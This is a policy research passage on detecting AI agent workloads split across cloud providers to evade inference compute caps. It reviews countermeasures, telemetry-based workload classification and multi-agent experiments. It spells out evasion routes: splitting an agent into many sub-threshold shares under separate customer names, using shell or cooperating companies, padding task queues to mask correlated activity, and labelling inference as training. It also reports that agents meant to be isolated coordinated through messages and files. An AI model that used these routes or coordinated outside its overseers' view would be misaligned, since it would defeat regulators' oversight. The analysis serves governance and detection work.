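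A normal training run that synchronised a 400-billion-parameter model 100,000 times, at two bytes per parameter, would exchange 80 petabytes. A threshold a thousand times lower would be 80 terabytes. A site sending 40 Mbit/s would pass that in about six months, so a cloud company that metered the traffic could notice it. Rahman's developer has no cloud company to meter its traffic, and 40 Mbit/s is less than the average American household's upload speed.

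### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures against companies and other non-state actors, against states, and by the burden they place on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
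| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the top four. A chip register works well against split training because splitting a run wastes computation, so the run needs more chips than it would on a single cluster. Location checks would time a chip's reply to a signal from a known server, since the reply can't travel faster than light. Many existing chips lack the firmware for such checks, so the gap would last until those chips wear out.

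Whistleblowing works because hundreds or thousands of sites need people to install and maintain them, and any of those people could report the operation. Rahman takes as a template the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar programme for illegal chip exports.

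A memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s would cut the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters and raise the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP by about half. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence that leads them to the others. Rahman also suggests financial investigation, because private buyers in market economies can't easily spend millions or billions of dollars on AI hardware unnoticed.

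Traffic monitoring does badly because most internet traffic is encrypted, and a site with spare bandwidth can make its traffic irregular. Rahman rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against non-state actors, and in his simulation, cutting the connection from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But elsewhere he calls caps "likely ineffective", because a developer with expensive hardware can buy a fast connection and no government could restrict everybody's broadband that severely. He backs only the memory and bandwidth proposals with simulated costs, and the other ratings are his judgement.

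### What changes when the workload is an agent

**Few capable providers.** Seferis and Fist's assumption would hold for shares close to the cap, since only a handful of companies could host them. It would not hold for shares just under the reporting threshold, because many smaller neoclouds might be able to host one. Ansari argues more generally that many small inference deployments together may use as much compute as one very large one without any of them being big enough to detect. There is still a lower limit on size. Kryś and colleagues point out that running even freely downloadable models at scale takes specialised machines, which are mostly in central clusters and too expensive for most people. A regulator could find the providers, but would need reports from a few hundred of them instead of ten.

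**Large data exchange.** The admitted failure case is how groups of agents normally work. If all 30,000 agents in the earlier example sent every token they wrote to another site, they would take about five months to pass the illustrative 80-terabyte limit. If they sent only summaries, at 1% of that volume, they would take more than 40 years. The linking algorithm adds together workloads that run side by side only if they pass this limit, so it would treat the shares of a split agent workload as unrelated.

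Seferis and Fist's second test also fails for agents. It treats outside traffic from a training-like workload as suspicious because a training run normally has no reason to communicate with the outside world, but agents browse the web and call outside tools all day.

The small amount of traffic also means that splitting an agent takes hardly any extra chips, because separate copies of a trained model have no weight updates to combine. In Rahman's model, by contrast, training with more than 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much on scattered sites as in one cluster.

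Memory also constrains inference less than training. Training takes about 14 bytes per parameter because the software has to store other data alongside the model, so Rahman's limit of 1,280 gigabytes leaves room to train a model with 91 billion parameters. Running a finished model takes about one byte per parameter or less, plus working space. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

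Training takes months, so inspectors have time to act before the model is finished, and an evader who needs three years has effectively lost. An agent, however, is useful from its first minute. An agent running at three times the cap would perform 2.3 × 10^27 operations in the 90 days between two of Aguirre's quarterly reports, more than twice the limit he proposes on the total computation behind an output. Detection would have to work within days or hours, which nothing in the training studies was designed to do.

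**Classification.** Providers can record the same measurements for inference as for training, but an inference cap can reverse the incentive to mislabel. Seferis and Fist worry about training disguised as inference, whereas an operator facing an inference cap might prefer to call its agent a training run. The classification algorithm accepts that declaration without checking it. Heim and colleagues expect chip use to be steadier in training than in inference, which would help a provider test the claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such differences may fade as training and inference converge.

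Training and inference already overlap when reasoning models are trained, because these models learn by generating many attempts at a problem and receiving a score for each. Kryś and colleagues say that this process can easily run the model a thousand times for each parameter update. The sites that generate attempts send back text and scores and don't have to synchronise with each other. A developer who spreads this work over several providers is doing large-scale split inference for training, and may well truthfully describe it as either training or inference. A statute would have to specify whether the cap applies to this work.

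### Adding up computing speed

Throughput is the part of Seferis and Fist's method that carries over best to inference, because inference caps also limit throughput. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both total operations and operations per second, so they can spot a customer working at a suspicious rate before it reaches a threshold on the total. They also note that inference compute tracks how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which is roughly what a cap is meant to limit. The argument that disguising a workload can only add to it still holds, since an operator can't reduce the number of chips it is billed for by changing its software.

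Seferis and Fist give no number for their throughput threshold, but their rule implies about 10^18 FLOP/s, the average rate of a 10^26-operation run spread over three years. Aguirre's reporting threshold for running models is the same, so a regulator could use one figure, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, to look for both split training and split agent workloads.

In the worked example, an operator runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, split into four shares. Each share is about 75 times the threshold, so the linking algorithm would immediately send all four customers for inspection. The inspectors would then find four agents, each running at 75% of the cap and apparently legal. They would discover the violation only if they asked where else the operator was renting.

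The method finds much less with 301 shares, each just under 10^18 FLOP/s and under its own customer name. The classification algorithm would flag each share as potential training after about 12 days, when it passes 10^24 operations. But the linking algorithm would connect each share to only one modest customer, and would not send that customer for inspection until its total reached 10^26 operations, more than three years later.

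To catch the second case, a regulator would have to drop the condition that the machines exchange data and add up everything a customer runs at the same moment across all providers. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single workload it runs. A total below the cap would therefore clear the customer, provided it has no other accounts. A higher total would only justify a closer look, because a large company may run dozens of unrelated services that together use more compute than any one system.

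### Which countermeasures still work

Rahman's strongest countermeasure loses most of its effectiveness when the evader rents chips. The chips running a split agent are in the data centres where they are supposed to be, and a register would show who owns them and where they are, but not whose software they are running. The operator also doesn't need extra chips, so none go missing.

Whistleblowing is also less effective, for a similar reason. The cloud companies' staff install and maintain the machines, and they see one ordinary customer. The operator's engineers and accountants would know about the whole system, but there might be only a few of them, whereas thousands of secret sites would need a large workforce. Surprise inspections of data centres would add little to what the provider's billing records show.

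Financial investigation carries over to inference better than the other countermeasures. Rent in the worked example is about $830,000 an hour, and whoever controls the agent has to get that money to the providers. Splitting the payments among 301 customers reduces each customer's share to about $24 million a year, but it creates 301 trails that lead back to the same source of funds. Financial investigation would be much less useful if the cap were low enough for small companies to exceed it.

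### Identity and information sharing

Since shares of a workload that barely communicate can't be linked by their traffic, a regulator has to link them by customer. The linking algorithm already relies on this, because it starts from one customer's ID. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers protect privacy by reporting under identifiers instead of legal names, but they do not explain how two providers would arrive at the same identifier for a customer who registered with each under a different company. If the identifiers differ, the algorithm runs separately on each company and does not add their shares together.

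In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that providers share information to identify customers who split compute purchases across companies, and warned that shell companies could hide the real owner. Heim and colleagues add that the number of relevant customers is small, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly. Their argument holds for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but not for one that thousands of start-ups could reach. They also caution that sharing client details raises commercial and antitrust problems for competing cloud companies.

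Kryś and colleagues consider how to use the volume of data that a group of machines sends, and the internet addresses it contacts, to detect a training run split among cloud providers. They conclude that detection will be difficult unless the providers share information, and that work on KYC and workload monitoring is moving too slowly given the risk.

Network addresses would be more useful than traffic volume for detecting a split agent. If providers pooled their connection records, a regulator could see that machines rented by two apparently unrelated customers were in constant contact, even if they exchanged only a few kilobytes at a time. But businesses routinely connect services in different clouds, and traffic sent through an intermediary server would not show the link directly. Contact between machines could support a suspicion but would be weak evidence by itself.

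Even if a regulator knew every beneficial owner, adding up compute by owner could miss violations of Aguirre's rule, because the rule applies to a single system, which several companies could run together. Two independent companies could each rent the compute for half of one agent under their real names and exchange the results. Both would pass their identity checks, and no total by owner would combine their shares. The regulator would need to learn of their agreement from a contract, an informant or the agent's logs.

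## Experiments on running agents and models across separate sites

The calculations so far assume that the parts of an agent can work far apart without losing much performance. Engineers have tested this, mostly to pool spare chips or to get better answers. The loss depends on what they split. An operator can spread the layers of one model over several sites, so that each site does part of the work on every token, or it can run a complete model at each site and have the agents send each other text. Spreading the layers across an ocean makes an agent several times slower, while exchanging text adds little delay, so an operator near the proposed cap would almost certainly run complete models that exchange text.

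### One model spread over distant sites

A language model processes text through dozens of layers, one after another. It writes one token at a time and can't start a token until it knows the previous one, because each new token becomes part of the input. If half the layers are in Virginia and half in Frankfurt, the intermediate results for every token have to cross the Atlantic and come back before the model can start the next one. Training needs fewer exchanges between sites because the whole text already exists and the model can process every position in one pass. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, calculate that training an n-layer model on a text of t tokens takes a number of communication rounds proportional to n, while generating the same text takes a number proportional to n × t.

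Suppose a model needs 20 milliseconds (ms) to compute a token on one cluster, which gives 50 tokens a second. If its operator splits the layers between two sites with a round trip of 100 ms, each token takes 120 ms and the speed falls to 8.3 tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer then takes two minutes instead of 20 seconds. With four sites in a ring, each 50 ms from the next, a token spends 200 ms in transit and the speed drops to 4.5 tokens a second. Faster chips would hardly help, since two sites could not exceed 10 tokens a second even if the computation took no time.

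Operators can also divide the work within each layer, as they usually do inside a data centre, but then the chips have to exchange results after every layer. At 50 ms per exchange, a model with 60 layers would need at least three seconds per token. Even between neighbouring chips, this communication can take 30–40% of the time a model takes to generate text, according to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026).

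Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and run the model together over the internet. They measured the system's speed on simulated networks with different delays.

| Model and hardware in Petals | Tokens a second, round trip under 5 ms | Tokens a second, round trip 100 ms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), 3 servers | 2.29 | 1.57 | 31% |
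| BLOOM (176 billion), 3 servers | 1.66 | 1.23 | 26% |
| BLOOM, 12 smaller servers | 1.24 | 0.57 | 54% |
| BLOOM, 10 servers with ten users at once | 1.05 | 0.34 | 68% |

In both three-server tests, the longer network delay added about 0.2 seconds to each token. This matches the expected two round trips, since generating each token takes four one-way trips, from the user through the three servers and back. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made almost no difference, because only a few kilobytes cross the network for each token. Petals ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens a second on 14 real servers spread across Europe and North America.

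These speeds are now mainly of historical interest, and the percentage losses look mild only because the chips were slow. Network delay matters much more when computation is fast. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) ran the first two and last two layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on a local graphics card and the other 28 on a rented chip about 78 ms away. Each token took 120 ms, 64% of it due to the network. The split model generated 8.3 tokens a second, against about 39 on the local card alone. Cunningham projects 7.0 tokens a second for a 100 ms round trip.

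Software can recover some of the lost speed by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in a single trip. In Cunningham's tests this raised the average speed only to 9.3 tokens a second, because the system accepted about 1.2 tokens per trip. Very large models would lose proportionally less speed, since they take longer to compute each token while the trip takes just as long. Cunningham estimates 3–5 tokens a second for a split model of 405 billion parameters, but did not measure one.

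Unreliable connections slow a split model further. Borzunov and colleagues simulated failures with a smaller version of BLOOM. When 1% of transfers failed, the speed of a system that restarted after each failure dropped from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18. Their method, which keeps a copy of earlier results so that another server can take over, dropped from 11.4 to 3.38.

Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven consumer graphics cards in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 ms. Their system processed an average of 1.58 times as many requests as HexGen, an earlier system for scattered hardware, and up to 3.6 times as many. The developers ran the test themselves and did not compare the result with a single cluster. For speed, they kept all the layers of each copy of the model within one region and used as few machines per copy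 as possible, because sending data between machines could take longer than the computation. They increased capacity by adding more copies.

An operator with thousands of agents might accept slower agents if the chips stayed busy. While one agent's token is in transit, the chips can work on tokens for others. In the two-site example, keeping the chips busy would take about six times as many agents in progress, and enough memory to hold all of their texts. Petals gives some support for this. When Borzunov and colleagues raised the delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms, processing speed fell by 65% for one short text but by only 38% for 64 at once. They measured the processing of existing text, which is easier to batch than generating new text.

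Splitting the layers means that no site has to hold a complete model. That could help an evader under a registration limit of 16 H100s, but not under Aguirre's thresholds, since a share of 1,007 H100s has about 80 terabytes of memory and can hold dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model. Splitting the layers would also be much easier to notice. Cunningham's sites exchanged about 8 kilobytes per token in each direction, some 2,000 times the size of the token. If 30,000 agents each wrote eight tokens a second this way, they would pass the illustrative 80-terabyte limit for linking training workloads in about 11 hours rather than five months.

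### Reading at one site and writing at another

Operators can also separate the two phases of inference. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt and stores the results in its chips' memory as a key-value (KV) cache. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer, using the cache for each token. Many data centres run the phases on different groups of chips and send the cache from one to the other.

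The cache is far larger than the text. Borzunov and colleagues put it at 9.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3, whereas the tokens themselves take up about 8 kilobytes. Many newer models store several times less per token, but their caches are still vastly larger than the text. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, for one application in records from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, sending the cache typically took 10% longer than reading the prompt. The problem is worse for agents because each tool call adds a short result to a long text, so the system often moves the whole cache to process a few new tokens.

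*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a way to split inference between data centres. Special clusters read long prompts and stream the resulting cache over ordinary Ethernet to the cluster that writes the answer. The system uses the remote clusters only for requests with a lot of new text, where the faster reading justifies the transfer, and keeps short requests local. *KVCompass* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding which region already holds a cache for the start of a prompt. Its test network covered three continents.

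Both systems assume that one operator runs compatible software and the same model at every site. *Prefill-as-a-Service* connects its clusters through private links between virtual networks or through dedicated lines. An operator who wanted to move caches between independent providers would probably need similar links, and the companies that supply them would have a record of both ends. Sending the text and processing it again at the other site would be simpler.

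### Complete models that exchange text

In the most common design for teams of agents, a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this design in Claude's research feature. The lead agent plans the research and starts three to five sub-agents, which search the web in parallel and report back. It then either starts more sub-agents or writes the answer. Each sub-agent has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so together they can go through much more material than one agent could. If the sub-agents ran at different sites, only the task descriptions and condensed findings would have to travel between sites.

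A team of agents led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

The team also used much more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which Anthropic gives as the main reason such systems work. That makes the result more relevant to someone evading a cap, whose aim is to use more computation.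 However, the result comes from an internal test that outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic also reports that switching to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet 3.7 did.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held the budget constant. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same prompts and the same maximum number of steps in total, and tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides the single agent, there were four team structures:

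- independent agents, whose results the system simply joined together;
- a centralised team under an orchestrator;
- a decentralised team, in which every agent debated with every other;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

| Test | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to it | Worst team, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
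| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory filings while another looked at news and a third at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tests and team structures.

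In the finance test, the independent agents never communicated while they worked, yet they scored 57% higher than a single agent. This is awkward for a regulator, because an agent split across sites in this way would send almost nothing between them until the end. The same arrangement scored 35% below the single agent in the web search test, so it does not suit every task.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, today's stronger models would gain less from extra agents on these tests, though people may give them harder work. The researchers' statistical model explains only about a third of the variation in results on data it had not seen. The two software tests used only 20 tasks for each combination.

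Their teams had at most four agents, while an operator at the proposed cap could run thousands or millions. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in web development tasks was lowest with around eight agents and rose beyond that. Outside of experiments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated by exchanging messages and files.

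### How much faster more agents can finish

However well the agents cooperate, the part of a job that they can't share limits the gain from adding more. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, expresses this as

S = 1/((1−p) + p/N)

where p is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, N is the number of agents, and S is how many times faster the job finishes than with one agent.

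Suppose one agent would take 200 hours to review a large collection of company filings. It would spend an hour planning, 198 hours reading and an hour writing the report. Only the reading can be split among agents, so p is 0.99. A thousand agents would finish in 2 hours 12 minutes, 91 times faster than one agent, and three thousand would finish in 2 hours 4 minutes. An operator who broke the cap to triple the number of agents would save eight minutes, and no number of agents could finish in under two hours.

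Breaking a cap is more useful than this suggests, because an operator can also make the job bigger. With 3,000 agents it could review three times as many filings in the same 2 hours 12 minutes, as long as planning and writing took no longer. The extra computation also helps when many agents try the same problem and only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in a program, 1,000 attempts succeed about 10% of the time and 3,000 succeed about 26% of the time. Both benefits depend on a quick way to check the results, because otherwise the lead agent becomes the bottleneck.

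A cap on FLOP/s therefore limits how much an agent can do in parallel more than how fast it can work through a single chain of reasoning. A lone agent working step by step through a long proof or plan gets no faster when its operator rents from a second provider. Splitting helps an operator who has already filled the cap with parallel work and has more of it to do.

### What using several providers adds

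Network delay only slightly slows agents that exchange text, as calculated earlier, because they wait for one round trip per message, not one per token. The delay depends on the provider's network as well as on distance. Cunningham rented chips in Texas from two companies and found that one sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip from 80–100 ms to 200–400 ms.

Waiting for other agents causes more delay than the network does. As of 2025, Anthropic's lead agent waited for every sub-agent in a batch to finish before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Parts of a workload that run on different chips, or with providers that are busy at different times, would probably finish further apart than parts that run in one cluster.

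An operator who rents chips and has a model's parameters can install the same model at every site. One who buys access through hosted model APIs has to use what each seller offers, and the sellers decide when to change versions. Anthropic warns that small changes to the lead agent can change the behaviour of sub-agents unpredictably, and it moves its own agents to new versions gradually. Models also respond differently to the same team structure. In Kim and colleagues' finance test, a centralised team improved the scores of Google's models by 164% and those of OpenAI's by 70%. Mixing models is possible, as Anthropic does with Opus and Sonnet, but the operator would have to test and tune each combination.

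**Shared memory.** A single agent remembers everything it has done, up to the limit of its context window. Agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Agents that edit the same files also need one up-to-date copy. The operator could keep it with one provider, but that provider could then see machines at all the others regularly connecting to it.

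When an agent passes its work to another provider, the cache normally stays behind, so the receiving model has to read the text again. At the earlier base case's 98 billion FLOP per token, reading 100,000 tokens takes about 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds on one H100 at full speed, and costs less than a cent. Passing the full text back and forth at every step would become expensive, but passing a 2,000-token summary instead would cut the work by a factor of 50.

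The extra tokens that agents use to coordinate are the largest measurable cost. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, independent teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent, centralised teams 285% more and hybrids 515% more. An operator with a team at one site already pays for most of this, so splitting the team adds only the cost of extra coordination between sites. Charges for outgoing data would be small. If 30,000 agents sent every token they wrote to another provider at ten cents a gigabyte, the operator would pay about $50 a day, compared with roughly $49,000 for the chips at the October rental price.

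Running on several clouds also means maintaining separate accounts, security settings and monitoring, and it adds more places where something can fail. Anthropic writes that restarting a long-running agent after an error is expensive, so its system saves regular checkpoints and resumes from them. An agent split across sites would need checkpoints that the other sites could use.

### Which workloads an operator could split

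The loss from a split depends mainly on how often the parts need each other's results. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the experiments above, because neither Anthropic nor Kim and colleagues set out to compare a team at one site with the same team spread over several.

| Workload | What the sites exchange | Likely loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at one problem, with an automatic check | Final answers | Very small |
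| Broad research or document review under a lead agent | Tasks and summaries | Small |
| Work on one large software project | File changes and repeated context | Moderate, and higher where the parts of the program depend on each other |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | The full state at each step | Large, with no gain from extra agents |
| One model with its layers at distant sites | Intermediate results for every token | Several times slower for each agent |

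Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding offered less parallel work than research and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the table's moderate rating for software development could already understate what a team of agents split across sites can do.

Completely independent workloads don't need to be hidden, because under Aguirre's causal graph, two jobs whose results never affect each other are separate systems, and each may run at up to the cap. An operator can benefit from evasion when thousands of agents work separately for hours and a coordinator then combines their findings. This is also the pattern that works best across distant sites.

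None of these experiments tested evasion of a cap. A direct test would run the same large team of agents in one cluster and then across several independent providers, and compare quality, speed and cost. The evidence for the small losses in the top two rows of the table comes from teams of a few agents and from calculations of delays. An operator with tens of thousands of agents might run into coordination problems that these small teams did not have.

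## Tests of what providers and chips can measure

An operator who splits an agent across several providers is relying on no one seeing the whole workload. Each provider can tell how many of its chips a customer is using, how busy they are and, fairly reliably, whether they are training a model or running one. It can often do this from records it already keeps for billing. Tests so far have not shown that any of these measurements can link the part of an agent running at one provider to a part running at another.

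### Records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that cloud providers hold into five kinds, using privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify or distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
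| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

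Billing records are the most useful of these for enforcing a cap because they are the hardest to falsify and show how many chips a customer has at any moment. That number sets an upper limit on how fast the customer can run inference.

Heim and colleagues also describe ways to estimate how much computation a customer performs. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, though reading them may require a tool from the manufacturer. Power use is easier to measure, but it does not rise in proportion to the work done, so a provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

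Companies that sell hosted model APIs, which Heim and colleagues don't count as compute providers, keep different records. Ansari reviewed the documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. All four count the tokens in every request, with separate counts for the tokens a model uses for internal reasoning and those it reuses from a cache of text it has already read.

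The separate count of cached tokens makes the conversion from tokens to FLOP more accurate. Suppose an agent sends a prompt of 100,000 tokens, of which 98,000 are cached, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. At the earlier figure of 98 billion FLOP per token, a regulator who saw only the total would calculate about 10^16 FLOP. But the model processed only 2,500 new tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or about a fortieth of the regulator's estimate.

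The seller of a hosted model also receives the text of each request, which a company that rents out chips does not normally see. But the seller's chips usually serve many customers at once, so measurements from one chip reveal little about any particular customer. Ansari found no vendor that reports energy use per request, and he rates this kind of monitoring as speculative.

### Telling training from inference

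Workload classification means inferring from measurements what kind of computation a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used records of more than 3,000 jobs to tell apart AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The people running the jobs also had no reason to disguise them.

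Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested the harder case in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips have provided since the Pascal generation of 2016. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving between the chip and the rest of the computer. Taking the readings once a second did not measurably slow the chips. WAVE, a more detailed method, adds 12 to 53 times the original running time, which would make it impractical for continuous monitoring.

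They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify training from 30 seconds of readings.

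The program was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. Five seconds of readings were almost as good as 30. When the researchers tested the program on a chip model left out of its training data, accuracy stayed above 99% on ordinary workloads.

The method works because calculating the adjustments to a model's parameters takes about twice as much computation as the prediction itself, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same text. The researchers also found that a single measure of chip activity was not enough to distinguish training from inference. Of 286 inference configurations, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. These included language models reading prompts, which agents spend much of their time doing. The program avoids this problem by looking at how the readings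 change over time.

A false alarm rate of 3% would still matter, because most cloud customers are probably not secretly training models. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The program would catch about 99 of them and flag about 300 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider could reduce this by combining the results from many hours of a job, though this would help less if the program repeatedly misclassified the same unusual workload. The researchers also point out that a provider can raise the level of certainty required to flag a job, but the program would then miss more training.

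### Customers who disguise their work

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to hide training and then retrained the detection program on them. The program caught every example of the disguises it had been trained on. To test it on new ones, they withheld one of their 20 families of disguises at a time.

| Test | Training detected |
|---|---|
| New disguises, average, without knowledge of the program | 95.2% |
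| New disguises, average, including those designed with knowledge of the program | 92.2% |
| New disguises on several chips at once | At least 99.6% |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of the program | 43–87% |

The result for several chips is the most relevant to AI governance, because no one can train a large model on a single chip. Chips that train together have to exchange data in recognisable patterns, which gives the detection program more signals to use. The last row is a reason to keep the details of any real detection program secret.

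Each test used a single server with at most eight chips. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The inference runs did not include a service handling many users at once, which is a large part of what data centres do. All the chips were Nvidia's, and none of the disguises involved rewriting the chips' low-level software. The results give good reason to expect that providers could detect hidden training, but a share of 1,007 chips, let alone 75,800, is far larger than anything tested.

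The readings also have to be genuine. This is a reasonable assumption when the provider controls the machine's operating system and the customer only runs programs on it. It is less safe when the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, as large AI companies sometimes do, or when the suspect owns the data centre.

### Why classification does not add up an agent's inference

This research was designed to enforce limits on training. Each share of a split agent runs a finished model, so the program would correctly label it as inference, and the operator would not need to disguise it. To enforce an inference cap, a regulator has to know how much inference belongs to one agent, and readings from one site do not show that.

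Even the amount of computation on a single chip is hard to work out from the nine readings. Nvidia's utilisation percentage measures how much of the time the chip was running anything, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can look fully busy. If the chip ran at only 20% of its peak speed, as the base case assumes, a provider that relied on a reading close to 100% would overestimate the computation by a factor of about five.

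The readings also don't show whether busy chips are serving one agent or many unrelated products. WAVE can tell families of inference workload apart with 87–93% accuracy, so a provider might use it to learn that two customers were running similar models. That would be weak evidence that they were running the same agent, since many customers run the same freely available models.

A regulator who collected readings from several providers could look for shares of a workload that become busy and go quiet together, as they might when a coordinating model hands out work. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this method. It would probably produce many false matches, because unrelated services also get busier when people in the same time zone start work. An operator could also hide the pattern by giving each share a queue of tasks long enough to keep its chips always busy.

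Their tests also did not include inference disguised as training, which an inference cap might encourage. The argument from energy doesn't help here, because although training requires extra energy, a customer can easily use that energy for something else.

### Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms

Ansari identified twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it runs and rated how close each one is to use. Six are for monitoring, seven for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial basis today, including token accounting, customer identification, access controls and rate limits. Two need two or three years of more development, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

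Ansari's count of fifteen deployable mechanisms overstates how ready they are. He counts a mechanism as deployable if at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially, even if nobody uses it to enforce a law. He relied on providers' own documentation of what they do, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026, and searched it by keyword instead of reading it in full.

He then assessed how well each mechanism would work against people with different resources and roles. A deployer runs a model on infrastructure it controls, while a user sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The numbers below show how many of the twenty mechanisms he considers adequate against each group.

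| Resources | Against a deployer | Against a user |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 13 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 |
| High, such as a state | 0 | 3 |

He rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and three partly effective. The three are rate limits, cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and tool calls, and proof from protected hardware of which software is running. Most of the others fail because they depend on a cooperative company running the machines, and a state can run its own.

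This is a serious weakness in any inference cap, but it is not specific to splitting. A state that runs everything in its own data centres doesn't need to spread an agent among commercial providers. In the table, an operator that splits its agent is closest to a deployer if it rents chips and runs its own model, though its host still keeps records. If it buys access to hosted models, it is a user. An operator that can pay for computation at the scale of the cap would have at least medium resources, so between two and six mechanisms would be adequate against it, or fewer if it is a state.

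Even these numbers probably overstate how well the mechanisms would work against splitting, because Ansari judged each mechanism on its own task. A token counter can accurately count a user's tokens at one provider without measuring what the same user buys elsewhere.

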